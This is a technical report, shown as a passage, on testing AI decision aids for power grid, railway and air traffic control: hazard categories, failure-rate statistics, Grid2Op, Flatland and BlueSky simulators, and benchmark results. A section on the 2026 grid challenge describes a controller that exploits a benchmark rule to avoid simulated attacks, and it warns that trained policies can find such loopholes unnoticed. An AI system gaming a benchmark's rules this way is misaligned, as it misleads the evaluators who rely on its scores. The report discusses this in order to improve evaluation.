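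*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applying this list to a grid assistant separates errors that a single score would combine.

| Unsafe control action | Example | Count it as |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | A line will overload in 20 minutes and no recommendation appears | Missed alarm |
| Provided and harmful | The proposed switching action overloads a neighbouring line | Bad recommendation |
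| Wrong time or order | A sound redispatch proposal appears after the last time to decide | Missed alarm |
| Wrong duration | The proposal keeps a line open for so long that the grid breaks the N-1 rule | Bad recommendation |

Missed alarms and bad recommendations need separate definitions and denominators. To find missed alarms, testers run every scenario without intervention and note each overload that develops. The assistant misses an overload if it offers no remedy in time, and the miss rate is misses divided by overloads. To find bad recommendations, testers apply each recommendation in the simulation and check whether it leaves the old overload in place, creates a new one or breaks the N-1 rule. The error rate is bad recommendations divided by all recommendations. An assistant that gives 1,000 recommendations, 990 of them sound, is 99 per cent accurate by this second measure even if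 it missed 100 of 1,100 overloads. The GridOptions tool, one of the first AI-based decision aids in a grid control room, offers operators a set of plans. Every plan from such a tool should have to pass, because the operator may choose any of them.

A blackout is an outcome for the whole network, and its rate is measured per hour of operation. It can happen without any error by the assistant, if a storm takes out more lines than any action could compensate for. A bad recommendation does no harm if the operator rejects it. Tjhay and colleagues also measure the reward per action, which shows unnecessary interventions even when there is no blackout.

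Some failures appear only when a person has to use the output. Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. They based it on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. The failures they list include recommended sequences that keep changing and sequences that take too long to understand. Either can lead controllers to ignore the assistant or to follow it without understanding it. A pass criterion for the first failure might limit how often a recommendation may change within ten minutes when nothing new has happened.

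The final pass decision must still combine the counts. GS and colleagues record a run as failed if the controller misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit. One of their simulated cars completed its task in all 10,000 runs but exceeded the safety limit in 19.5 per cent of them. A controller can also achieve a perfect safety record by ending every run immediately.

### Safety integrity levels and accuracy

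Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the tolerable rate of dangerous failures per function for each railway safety integrity level. The last column converts these rates into years.

| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | About one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

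They also write that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy and that this falls short of the levels. The conclusion may well be right, but the two figures measure different things. Accuracy is a share of answers on a test set, and a hazard rate is a number of dangerous failures per hour of use. Converting one into the other takes at least four quantities:

hazard rate = N × e × h × u

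The hazard rate per hour is N × e × h × u, where N is the number of decisions per hour, e the share that are wrong, h the share of wrong decisions that would be dangerous, and u the share of dangerous ones that nobody catches. If an assistant makes 12 recommendations an hour with 99 per cent accuracy, one error in 1,000 is dangerous, and operators overlook one dangerous error in 100, the hazard rate is 12 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, within the range for level 1. If tired operators overlook half of the dangerous errors, the rate rises to 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high for any level, even though the model's accuracy is the same.

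Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, carries out such a derivation for a system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while they taxi. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six, so a miss requires seven or more failed images. Pai concludes that the model may miss the sign in up to 10 per cent of individual images. With that rate, the probability of missing the sign altogether is

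Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. A model with 90 per cent accuracy per image therefore meets the objective comfortably, provided that its errors are independent. If fog spoiled all 12 images together, the probability of a miss could approach 10 per cent, or 500 times the limit. An evaluator should look hardest at this assumption, because successive measurements of a grid or a traffic sector resemble each other just as successive images do.

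A low failure rate in tests is also not enough to justify a level. Pai explains that established aviation guidance avoids assigning failure probabilities to software and instead calls for rigorous development.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a system fails in a share p of independent runs. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

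(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n for large n.

Three hundred runs without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent. To show a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a company needs about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or 34,000 years. Even showing that the rate is below the upper limit of level 1 takes 34 years. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same rule to a target of 10⁻⁹ per run and calculates that three billion runs are needed.

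Simulation shortens the wait. The controller built by Krame Kadurha and colleagues needed roughly 84 seconds of computing per simulated week. At that rate, the 1.8 million weeks in 34,000 years would take under five years on one machine, or about two days on a thousand, not counting the time needed to run the simulator itself. A large company could afford that. But the result would show how the controller performs only in the simulator, and nobody can show that a simulator reproduces every dangerous event that occurs once in 10,000 years. Claims about failures this rare therefore have to rest partly on conventional protection whose failure rates engineers already know.

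When failures do occur, the evaluator needs a confidence interval for the failure rate. The same controller completed 189 of 208 simulated weeks in its final test, so it failed in 19, or 9.1 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 14 per cent per week. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of 19 or more failures would be 2.5 per cent, and if it were at the upper end, the chance of 19 or fewer would be the same. A company with a limit of 10 per cent could not pass this controller, because the upper end is above the limit even though the measured rate is below it. GS and colleagues rejected one controller for this reason. It failed in 4.6 per cent of runs, but the upper bound was 5.1 per cent and the limit was 5 per cent.

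Requiring a perfect record is the cheapest test to plan, but it rejects many good systems. For a limit of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the company needs 299 runs with no failure, 473 with one or 628 with two. A controller whose true rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula that accounts for both kinds of mistake:

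n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

In this formula, p₀ is the limit and p is the failure rate the company expects. a and b come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted risks of failing a good system and of passing a bad one. With p₀ = 1 per cent, p = 0.5 per cent, a 20 per cent risk of failing the good system (a = 0.84) and a 5 per cent risk of passing the bad one (b = 1.64), the test needs about 2,000 runs, with up to 12 failures allowed.

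The calculation above requires 22 runs to show 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 may be enough, which must depend on extra assumptions. Testers also have to fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep going until the bound drops below the limit, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds, unless they use wider bounds designed for continuous checking. The confidence level also fails to hold when they test many conditions and want every result to be correct at once. GS and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted error among the conditions. The runs must also be independent, so testers can't count 50 weeks from one mild winter as 50 separate runs.

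### Why a benchmark gives no field rate

A failure rate of 9.1 per cent over a week is about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, nearly 60 times the upper limit of level 1. This comparison would understate the controller's risk of failure in one respect, but overstate it in another because the benchmark's outages are unusually frequent and severe. It schedules an unannounced line outage about every 32 hours in each of three regions, or about 16 attempts a week, and favours heavily loaded lines. Real grids seldom have such weeks, though the benchmark is still useful for comparing controllers.

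The number of outages that occur also depends on the controller. The benchmark cancels an attempted outage if one of the region's eligible lines is already disconnected, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues openly exploited this rule by keeping selected lines disconnected. Over 764 weeks, their controller faced 62 outages, compared with 2,378 when they switched this tactic off. A storm can cause an outage even when another line is already disconnected, so the 9.1 per cent partly reflects a defence that would not work against storms.

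Wiesbrock shows the general problem with a program that recognizes 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, and one with the opposite mix measures 86. Neither figure is right for Germany, where the ratio of dogs to cats is about three to four and the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent. The correction is to weight each class of conditions by how often it occurs in use:

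field rate = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

where q is the share of time a class takes up in the field and p is the failure rate within it. If a controller failed in 9 per cent of weeks with severe outages and 0.1 per cent of the rest, and severe weeks made up 2 per cent of the year, its field rate would be about 0.28 per cent per week. Importance sampling uses the same correction deliberately, so that testers can run rare faults often.

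The correction works only if the test includes every class that occurs in the field, but the 208 weeks contain no sample of ordinary operation. Each class must also be narrow enough that the failure rate is about the same throughout it. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the classes until this is true, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically. The uncertainty must also be recalculated, because a heavily weighted class with few runs can account for most of it.

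### Choosing the thresholds

An absolute threshold starts from the harm that society will tolerate. CENELEC's *SIST-TP CLC/TR 50451:2007* (2007), an older European rail report, covers several ways to derive a tolerable hazard rate and apportion it to individual functions. One is quantitative risk analysis, and another, known as MEM, starts from the lowest natural death rate in the population and allows a technical system to add only a small fraction to it. Such a threshold doesn't depend on how well the candidate performs, so it is hard to adjust to suit the candidate. But as the arithmetic above shows, no realistic number of runs can confirm that a system meets the threshold for the worst outcomes.

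The same report includes GAMAB, a French principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. An evaluator can apply this by running the AI system and the present method on identical scenarios. Krame Kadurha and colleagues compared versions of their controller this way. With the selected lines opened, the controller completed 60 weeks that it otherwise lost, and lost 33 that it otherwise completed. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only 0.7 per cent of the time. The calculation uses only the 93 weeks with different outcomes, so paired tests need fewer runs. Both versions are also tested on the same artificial schedule. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove equality, so the company has to state beforehand how much worse a result it would accept. The present method may also be hard to test,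 because human operators can't work through 2,000 simulated weeks.

Operators are the best source for thresholds in their own work, such as how many false alarms per shift they can handle before they start ignoring them, but they have no experience that would help them judge a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Wiesbrock proposes that the customer and developer agree on a single document that sets out the operating limits, how often each condition occurs and the required quality. An independent tester can then use it to draw test cases.

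A grid assistant will probably need all these approaches, for different failures. The following hypothetical criteria use the envelope and definitions given earlier.

| Failure | Threshold | Basis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarm | Below 1% of overloads | Absolute, from the hazard analysis | 299 independent overloads without a miss, or 628 with two |
| Bad recommendation | Below 1% of proposals in each season and load band | Absolute, from the hazard analysis | The same numbers in each band |
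| Blackout | At most one percentage point more lost weeks than the present method | Comparison | Paired runs on identical weeks |
| False alarm | At most two per shift | Agreement with operators | Shadow operation |

The second row sets a limit for each band because an average can hide a bad result in one of them. Wiesbrock describes a detector that must miss at most one person in 10⁸. It misses one in 10¹⁰ people with light skin and two in 10⁸ people with dark skin. If the two groups are the same size, the detector meets the limit on average but exceeds it for half the population. A grid assistant could likewise fail too often on winter evenings and still pass on its yearly figures.

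## Choosing a simulator and a benchmark

Whether a system meets a criterion such as "fewer than 1 per cent of overloads missed" depends on how the simulator produces overloads. Many evaluators also use a benchmark, which is a simulator with fixed scenarios and a fixed score, to compare systems. The main open-source simulators are Grid2Op for grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. All three were made for research, so a network company will have to add to them to get evidence for a release.

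### What a test environment has to reproduce

The simulator has to be able to vary every condition in the operating envelope. If the envelope allows 5 per cent of measurements to be missing, testers need a way to remove measurements. The AI system should also receive only the information it would have in the control room. Research simulators often give the AI system the exact state of the network, whereas a real control room has only an estimate based on meter readings that can be late or wrong.

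Most research simulators pause while the controller computes, so testers must record the computing time to find the answers that would come too late. If the company wants to measure recovery, the simulation must also continue after a failure, but Grid2Op ends an episode at a blackout. The competition rules in CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020) then penalize the controller for the unsupplied power until the scheduled end of the episode, although real grids restart. Such a test can show how a controller recovers from an overload or a lost line, but not how it helps to restore supply.

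### Grid2Op, Flatland and BlueSky

| | Grid2Op | Flatland | BlueSky |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Line loadings, generation, consumption, switch positions | Track layout, train positions, destinations | Positions, heights, speeds and headings of aircraft |
| Actions | Switch a line, split a substation, redispatch, limit wind and solar output, use storage | For each train: left, right, forward, stop or no change | Change heading, height, speed or route |
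| Disturbances | Maintenance, sudden line outages, changing wind and demand | Train breakdowns | Wind, and events the tester writes into the scenario |
| Score | Operating cost plus blackout cost | Total reward of all trains, normalised | Chosen by the tester |
| Main simplification | Steady-state physics and synthetic data | Trains on a grid of square cells | Simplified aircraft, and pilots who comply at once |

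Grid2Op comes from RTE, which runs the French transmission grid. It usually advances in five-minute steps and calculates how power divides among the lines after each action. Every substation has two busbars by default, so one with seven connected elements has 2⁶ = 64 possible layouts, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing, and one with 17 has more than 65,000. In the 2020 competition, a line disconnected after a few steps of overload, or immediately if its flow exceeded twice the limit. A controller also had to wait three steps before acting on the same line or substation again.

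The 2020 rules calculate the cost of an episode as

cost = Σ (losses + redispatch) up to the blackout + Σ (unsupplied power × price × β) after it,

where β is greater than 1. Unsupplied power is far larger than losses or redispatch, so one early blackout can outweigh a whole week of savings.

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) points out that Grid2Op handles voltage and the balance between generation and consumption itself. Grid2Op's basic rules also leave out the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the next outage. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff of several grid companies, adds that operators cannot connect every element to every busbar, and that they do everything they can to prevent overheating instead of letting lines trip. According to *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski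 and colleagues, 2026), Grid2Op also omits the detailed behaviour of protective equipment and fast transients, the electrical swings that follow a fault or a switching action within seconds. A switching action that looks harmless in Grid2Op could therefore still cause trouble within seconds, so the company also needs to run the controller's typical actions through a dynamic simulation.

Flatland started at the Swiss railway company SBB, whose researchers wanted something simpler because rescheduling with every detail of a real railway was too slow for experiments (*Flatland Competition 2020*, 2021). *The Flatland Framework* (2025), a talk by the developers at FOSDEM, describes a two-dimensional map that needs only about ten types of cell, such as straight track, curves and switches. Two trains cannot occupy the same cell, so a bad decision can leave trains facing each other with no way out.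 This makes Flatland useful for testing whether a controller avoids gridlock, but much less useful for predicting delays in minutes, because its map leaves out gradients, signal positions and other things that determine how closely trains can follow each other.

Flatland Association's *Evaluation Metrics* gives the normalised return as the main score for the 2026 Flatland challenge. The calculation starts from the sum of the trains' rewards, which can hide how the delay is spread across trains. If the reward falls by one point per minute of delay, one train that is 60 minutes late lowers the sum as much as 60 trains that are each one minute late, although passengers would notice only the 60-minute delay. An evaluator should also ask for the distribution of delays.

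BlueSky, developed at Delft University of Technology, is a general air traffic simulator. The tester writes a scenario, and aircraft follow commands like those a controller would give. BlueSky has no built-in pass mark, so results from two studies are comparable only if both used the same traffic, minimum separation and scoring method. A realistic test also has to include the time it takes a controller to speak to a pilot and the pilot to respond. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers four nautical miles in 30 seconds, which is most of the usual five-mile separation.

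### What the grid benchmarks have found

RTE launched the competition series Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) in 2019. Van der Sar and colleagues trace its growth from a 14-bus grid (a bus is a point where lines, generators and consumers connect). At first, competitors could use only topology actions. In 2020 the organisers moved to 36 substations, and later that year they added an attacker that disconnects lines. A separate track used 118 substations and raised the renewable share of generation from 10 to 30 per cent. The 2021 competition rewarded controllers for warning the operator before failing, but limited how often they could give warnings. The 2022 competition, which the organisers repeated in 2023, used a generation mix with less than 3 per cent fossil fuel.

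Simple programs did well throughout. In 2020 an expert system that simulated 200 topology actions came second in the 118-substation track. The controller that came second in 2021 simulated 208 actions whenever the grid was in danger and took the one with the lowest peak line loading. In 2022 neither the second-placed nor the third-placed entry used a learned policy, and the second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning without getting better results. A supplier that offers a trained controller should therefore show that the controller beats a simple search through a few hundred actions.

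Competitors chose their own inputs and sets of actions, which made it hard to tell why one entry beat another. RL2Grid standardises both in 39 tasks with month-long episodes. It measures survival, the average share of an episode during which the grid stays up. On the 14-bus grid, a standard learning method scored 0.74, and 0.99 when Marchesini and colleagues added a rule to take no action while every line is below 95 per cent of its limit. With topology actions on the 118-bus grids, no method exceeded 0.28. The team limited computing to 48 hours, so longer training might improve these figures.

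MARL2Grid-TR divides a grid among several controllers, each responsible for its own area. On the 14-bus grid, with topology actions, the best method survived for 0.79 of an episode on average, compared with 0.18 for doing nothing. The versions trained to respect safety constraints reached at most 0.19. For redispatch on the 118-bus grid, Marchesini and colleagues tested on two years of data:

| Method | Average survival |
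|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.29 |
| Reconnect lines by a fixed rule | 0.34 |
| Worst learned method | 0.25 |
| Best learned method | 0.67 |

The first row shows that this controller, at 0.25, did worse than no controller. Without that row, 0.25 might look like a modest success. Average survival also doesn't show how often a controller completes an episode, which is what operators most want to know. If every episode lasts a week, a value of 0.67 could mean that two weeks in three finish and the rest fail immediately, or that every week ends in a blackout on the fifth day. Evaluators should report the number of completed episodes beside the average.

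### The AI4REALNET framework

AI4REALNET uses all three simulators. Bessa's *AINETUS* gives its dates as October 2023 to March 2027. According to CORDIS, the project's evaluation framework has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, and includes perturbation agents, which are test programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists what the protocol covers: technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the balance between AI and human decisions. Other measures cover operators' workload and trust. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns.

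A company can use this framework to find gaps in its test plan, but it still has to choose which indicators to base the release decision on. If all 62 indicators applied in all 12 scenarios, one system would produce 744 results, and a supplier could almost always find some good ones to advertise. The company should choose the indicators from the hazard analysis and name them before the first run.

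The project also planned three competitions for 2026, one for each simulator, and AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* lists comparative results and benchmark data among their aims. Egli (2026), in *Flatland-rl*, announced the railway competition in May. Entrants reschedule trains after unforeseen events and can use either reinforcement learning or conventional optimisation. Comparing the two is valuable because studies of learned methods often compare them only with each other. Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart (2026), in *Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling*, for example, report an improvement of up to 23 per cent over an earlier learned method on difficult Flatland problems. A railway that already has an optimiser would also need to know how the new method compares with that optimiser.

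Few results from the validation campaigns or from the railway and air traffic competitions are public yet. The grid competition has produced a detailed account of one entry, and the main lesson from that account is about the benchmark.

### The 2026 grid challenge

The grid has 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators, and each episode lasts a week. In each of three regions, the controller may change one substation and one line per step. The score for an episode is

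score = 0.8 × C_op + 0.2 × C_lc,

where C_op measures operating cost, including any blackout, and C_lc rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses. Both run from −100 to 100. C_op is 0 for doing nothing and 80 for a theoretical controller that only reconnects lines on a grid where overloads never trip anything. A controller with 70 for operation and 50 for renewables would score 66. If its operation score fell by 10 points, its renewables score would have to rise by 40 to compensate.

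The simulated attacker can disconnect 22 lines, divided among the regions in groups of 6, 10 and 6. Each attack lasts two hours on average. The attacker ranks the region's eligible lines by loading and gives the line at rank k, counting from 0, a weight of

4^(k/(n − 1)),

where n is the number of eligible lines. The most loaded line is thus four times as likely a target as the least loaded. In a region with six lines, their chances are about 30 and 7.5 per cent.

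This attacker never attacks the other 164 lines, so surviving it does not show that the grid meets the N-1 rule. To check that rule for one week, a tester would simulate the loss of each of the 186 lines at each of the week's 2,016 steps, which takes about 375,000 power-flow calculations. In 2020 CodaLab reported a speed of 618 simulated steps a second for a smaller grid on a desktop computer, so the check is practical even if the larger grid runs several times slower.

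The entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues chooses actions by simulation, without a learned decision rule. When the grid is under stress, it draws candidate actions from a library of 907 substation layouts, from estimates of what would happen if a line opened, and from optimisers that adjust generation and storage. It simulates the candidates ten minutes ahead and compares the resulting overloads, redispatch costs and wasted renewable energy. In the challenge, 99 per cent of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. The team also tried learned components that proposed actions, ranked them or chose them directly, but detected no benefit.

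In the final test, where it completed 189 of 208 weeks, the controller scored 64.39. Part of that result comes from the rule on cancelled attacks described earlier, which the controller exploits by keeping one eligible line open in each region. The team measured the effect in 764 local runs, and also ran two trivial controllers on the same weeks:

| Controller | Weeks completed | Attacks that took place |
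|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 |
| Without deliberately opening the lines | 679 | 2,378 |
| Do nothing | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnect lines | 92 | 3,513 |

An optimiser on its own completed only 70 weeks, although removing it from the full controller cut completions to 631. It proposes useful actions, but most of its solo runs failed because its proposals included generation changes that the power stations could not deliver. The full controller simulates the optimiser's proposals before acting on them.

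### Why fewer attacks do not show resistance

A simple model shows what the tactic changed. Let λ be the average number of attacks per week, v the probability that an attack causes a blackout, and b the rate of blackouts with other causes. When these rates are low,

blackouts per week ≈ λ × v + b.

A grid that resists attack has a low v. Keeping three lines disconnected reduced λ from about 3.1 attacks a week to 0.08, and the number of weeks with failures fell from 85 to 58. These figures would be possible even if v had stayed the same or risen. If a storm caused an outage, the grid would have three fewer lines to cope with it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that the figures measure exposure, and that an attacker able to choose another line could exploit the lost redundancy. Their controller also disconnects the selected lines without first simulating whether this is safe.

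The rule still helped the controller in the runs that produced the figure of 679. The controller no longer opened the lines itself, but it could still leave a line disconnected after an attack, which blocked further attacks in that region. Only about three of the roughly 16 attempted attacks scheduled each week succeeded.

The same rule distorts the results of the simplest baselines. Reconnecting lines normally strengthens a grid, and in the MARL2Grid-TR results above it did better than doing nothing. In the 2026 challenge, which is built on the same simulator, it did worse than doing nothing because each reconnection could expose a region to attack again.

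To measure resistance, testers should make the outages independent of the controller's behaviour. They can fix the time and line of each outage in advance, choose the next line if the controller has already opened the first, and count how often the grid survives the following hours. It also helps to ask someone outside the development team to search the rules for ways to score well without running the grid well. Here the team found and disclosed the loophole, but a trained policy can find the same one by trial and error without anybody noticing.

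### Validation sets and hidden tests

Competitions usually let teams test their controllers repeatedly on a validation set and then run the final version once on hidden scenarios. The 2020 competition allowed up to 20 submissions a day. Repeated testing favours controllers that suit the validation scenarios by luck. Suppose 14 controllers would each complete 90 per cent of weeks in the long run, and each runs 208 different weeks. The standard deviation of the measured rate is

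√(0.9 × 0.1 / 208) ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

On average, the best of 14 such results exceeds the true rate by about 1.7 standard deviations, which here is 3.5 points, or seven weeks. The bias is smaller when all the controllers run the same weeks, because they then share some of the chance variation.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations of 14 controller variants on the same 208 validation weeks. The submitted controller completed 184 validation weeks and 189 hidden weeks, so the completion counts show no sign of overfitting. But its score fell from 72.93 to 64.39, and the team has not isolated the cause. The controller may have been overfitted to the validation set. The scoring scale may also have contributed, because it compares each result with doing nothing. Under the 2020 rules, a controller scores 0 for completing an easy week if doing nothing would also have completed it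 at the same cost.

A smaller episode shows that results from ten scenarios are weak evidence. The team's program compared its chosen set of open lines with an alternative on ten training weeks. The alternative scored 16.5 points higher and replaced the original, but the validation score then rose by only 0.78, which was within the noise. When the program repeated the comparison in the final phase, the alternative scored 4.2 points lower.

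A hidden test set protects against memorised scenarios but not against a loophole that exists in every scenario. The 189 completed weeks came from hidden scenarios and still benefited from the cancelled attacks. An independent tester should therefore also keep some of the rules secret, such as how the attacker chooses lines.

The tester must also confirm that every run uses the same program in the same setting. In the local runs, the 2026 controller updated its estimates of how power would redistribute whenever the grid's layout changed. On the challenge platform, a software difference prevented these updates, so the controller kept using its estimates for the initial layout. The controller tested over the 764 local weeks therefore differed slightly from the one tested over the 208 final weeks.

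### Comparing the simulator with recorded events

A controller can also exploit errors in the simulator. The 2026 controller plans with nearly the same equations and protection rules that determine the test's outcome, so its forecasts miss little except unannounced outages. On a real grid, its model would contain errors. Testers can imitate these by giving the controller a model with slightly wrong line data while the test keeps using the correct data.

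To measure such errors, the company enters its recorded generation, consumption and switch positions into the simulator and compares the calculated flows with the metered ones. If the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 per cent of a line's limit, a line that the simulator shows at 98 per cent of its limit has a 16 per cent chance of being overloaded in reality. At 95 per cent, the chance is 0.6 per cent. The company can use this calculation to decide how much spare capacity a simulated action must leave to count as safe.

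A simulator can match ordinary hours well and still be wrong about faults, so the company should also replay past line trips, starting from the minute before each one, and check whether the simulator overloads the same lines in the same order. For a railway, the company can replay a day with a broken-down train and compare where the simulated and real delays spread. Project Bluebird has published a separate framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of its simulation of British airspace.

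Public data for checking grid simulators are limited. Grid2Op's benchmarks use realistic but synthetic records, and Marchesini and colleagues mention privacy as an obstacle to releasing real ones. RTE has published RTE7K, which covers the whole French transmission grid and three years of changes to its layout. It omits the power entering and leaving the grid at each point, which is needed to calculate the flows. According to LF Energy (2026), a competition to reconstruct these values for a 7,000-bus model began in September 2026. The result will be a more realistic test grid, but reconstructed values cannot replace a comparison with meter readings.

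Records also cover only the actions that operators took. This matters most for AI controllers, which may choose a substation layout that nobody has ever used. For those layouts, the company can compare the benchmark with the more detailed simulator that its engineers already trust. If their results differ on whether an action is safe, the test result for that action should not count until someone has found out why.

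## Testing under changed conditions

Even a simulator that matches the real network tests a controller only in the conditions the tester chooses. If these resemble the training conditions, a good score is weak evidence that the controller will cope with a heatwave or a newly opened line. Testers therefore change the conditions and measure how much the controller's performance drops.

### What can change

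| Source of the shift | Grid | Railway | Air traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand or weather | Electric cars charge at a new hour; a heatwave raises consumption | More trains per hour; longer delays than in training | Denser traffic; storms across the usual routes |
| Network | A line out for repair; a new substation | A closed platform track; a new junction | A redrawn sector |
| Equipment | New batteries; ageing cables | Trains that accelerate differently | Aircraft without the expected systems |
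| Observations | Missing or late meter readings | Wrong train positions | Noisy positions; lost communication |

Slow changes are easy to overlook. Ageing cables and transformers alter a grid's physical properties in small steps that often look like random noise (Zhang, 2026, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*).

If only the observations get worse, the network stays the same and so does the right action. If demand, equipment or the network changes, the right action may change too, and a system that keeps giving its old answer can be wrong. The stability property in ISO/IEC 24029-2, which requires an unchanged output, does not suit such a test. Ghamizi, Bojchevski and colleagues (2024), in *SafePowerGraph*, compare the system with a conventional solver instead. They call a model robust if

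‖h(x + δ) − g(x + δ)‖ ≤ μ for every permitted change δ,

where h(x + δ) is the model's answer in the changed conditions, g(x + δ) is the solver's answer in the same conditions, and μ is the largest acceptable error. The tester has to run the solver again for every changed case.

Air traffic researchers have tested several of these shifts. *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2021) trained a controller on the simplest of four airspaces and tested it on the other three without further training, at two traffic densities. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) used 100 three-hour periods of traffic and varied the number of aircraft, the noise in their positions, how many could communicate, and how many carried the separation system. Aircraft without the system kept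 their original height and speed, so the others had to avoid them.

Testing a system on harder conditions than it was trained on usually reveals more than testing it on easier ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Train Timetable Rescheduling with Graph Representation* (2024) reports that a model trained on small delays did less well when applied directly to major disruptions. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, found the same pattern in simulated aerial firefighting. A coordinator trained on the easier scenario did no better than random choices on the harder one, while one trained on the harder scenario kept most of its advantage on the easier one. A coordinator trained on both, with the same total budget, matched each specialist on the scenario that specialist was trained on.

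### Setting up the comparison

Testers freeze the system, including the model's weights and any prompt, warning threshold or fallback program, before the first run under changed conditions. If developers adjust the system after seeing the results, those conditions have become training conditions, and the next test needs new ones.

They then vary one factor at a time, because real conditions tend to change together. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained a traffic-light controller on one morning hour at a junction in Orem, Utah, and tested it on three other hours of the same day. They measured the shift as

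D = max |p_A(i) − p_B(i)|,

where p_A(i) and p_B(i) are the shares of vehicles making movement i, such as a left turn, in the two periods. If left turns rise from 20 to 24 per cent of traffic and no other share changes by more, D is 0.04.

| Hour | D | Share of vehicles that got through | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am (training) | 0 | 0.98 | 74 s |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 0.89 | 221 s |
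| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 0.70 | 315 s |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 0.66 | 635 s |

The two afternoon hours have almost the same D, but travel time is twice as long in the later one, so the mix of movements cannot fully explain the difference. Tonguz and Taschin therefore built artificial hours in which they varied the mix and the number of vehicles separately, then together in 91 combinations. On average, travel time rose by 42 per cent when D rose by 0.02 and by 76 per cent when they added 500 vehicles to the hour. The controller also did worse with fewer vehicles than in training, which congestion cannot explain. But they did not run a conventional signal program on the same hours, so their results don't show how much of the evening delay would have occurred under any controller.

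Training a second copy of the system on the changed conditions can also help separate the effects of unfamiliarity from those of difficulty. The gap between the two copies' results under those conditions estimates how much unfamiliarity reduces performance. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) included such a copy when they tested controllers for a 14-bus grid in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*. They trained the controllers to imitate slower search programs on the full grid and with each of six lines out of service, then tested them with two other lines out. Graph neural networks, whose calculations follow the grid's connections, generalised better to the new outages than fully connected networks. One of the two graph designs had done worse than the fully connected network on familiar layouts, so a ranking from familiar conditions may not hold after a change.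 The training and test data exclude days on which the search program failed, which probably removes some of the hardest situations.

Testers also run every condition on the same cases, as in the paired comparisons described earlier. The standard error of the average difference between two conditions is then

σ√(2(1 − r)/n),

where n is the number of cases, σ is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the correlation between a case's scores in the two conditions. With separate sets of cases, r is 0. With pairing, r might be 0.9, and the test needs only a tenth as many cases for the same precision.

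Small software differences can prevent methods from being tested under identical conditions. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) tested learned dispatching in the Flatland simulator at five traffic levels, from 7 to 80 trains. They gave every method the same timetables and track layouts, but some older methods needed an earlier version of the simulator, which generated different breakdown times. Some methods could therefore have scored better partly because their breakdowns happened at more favourable times, although the use of 50 random seeds makes a large effect less likely.

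### A station with closed tracks

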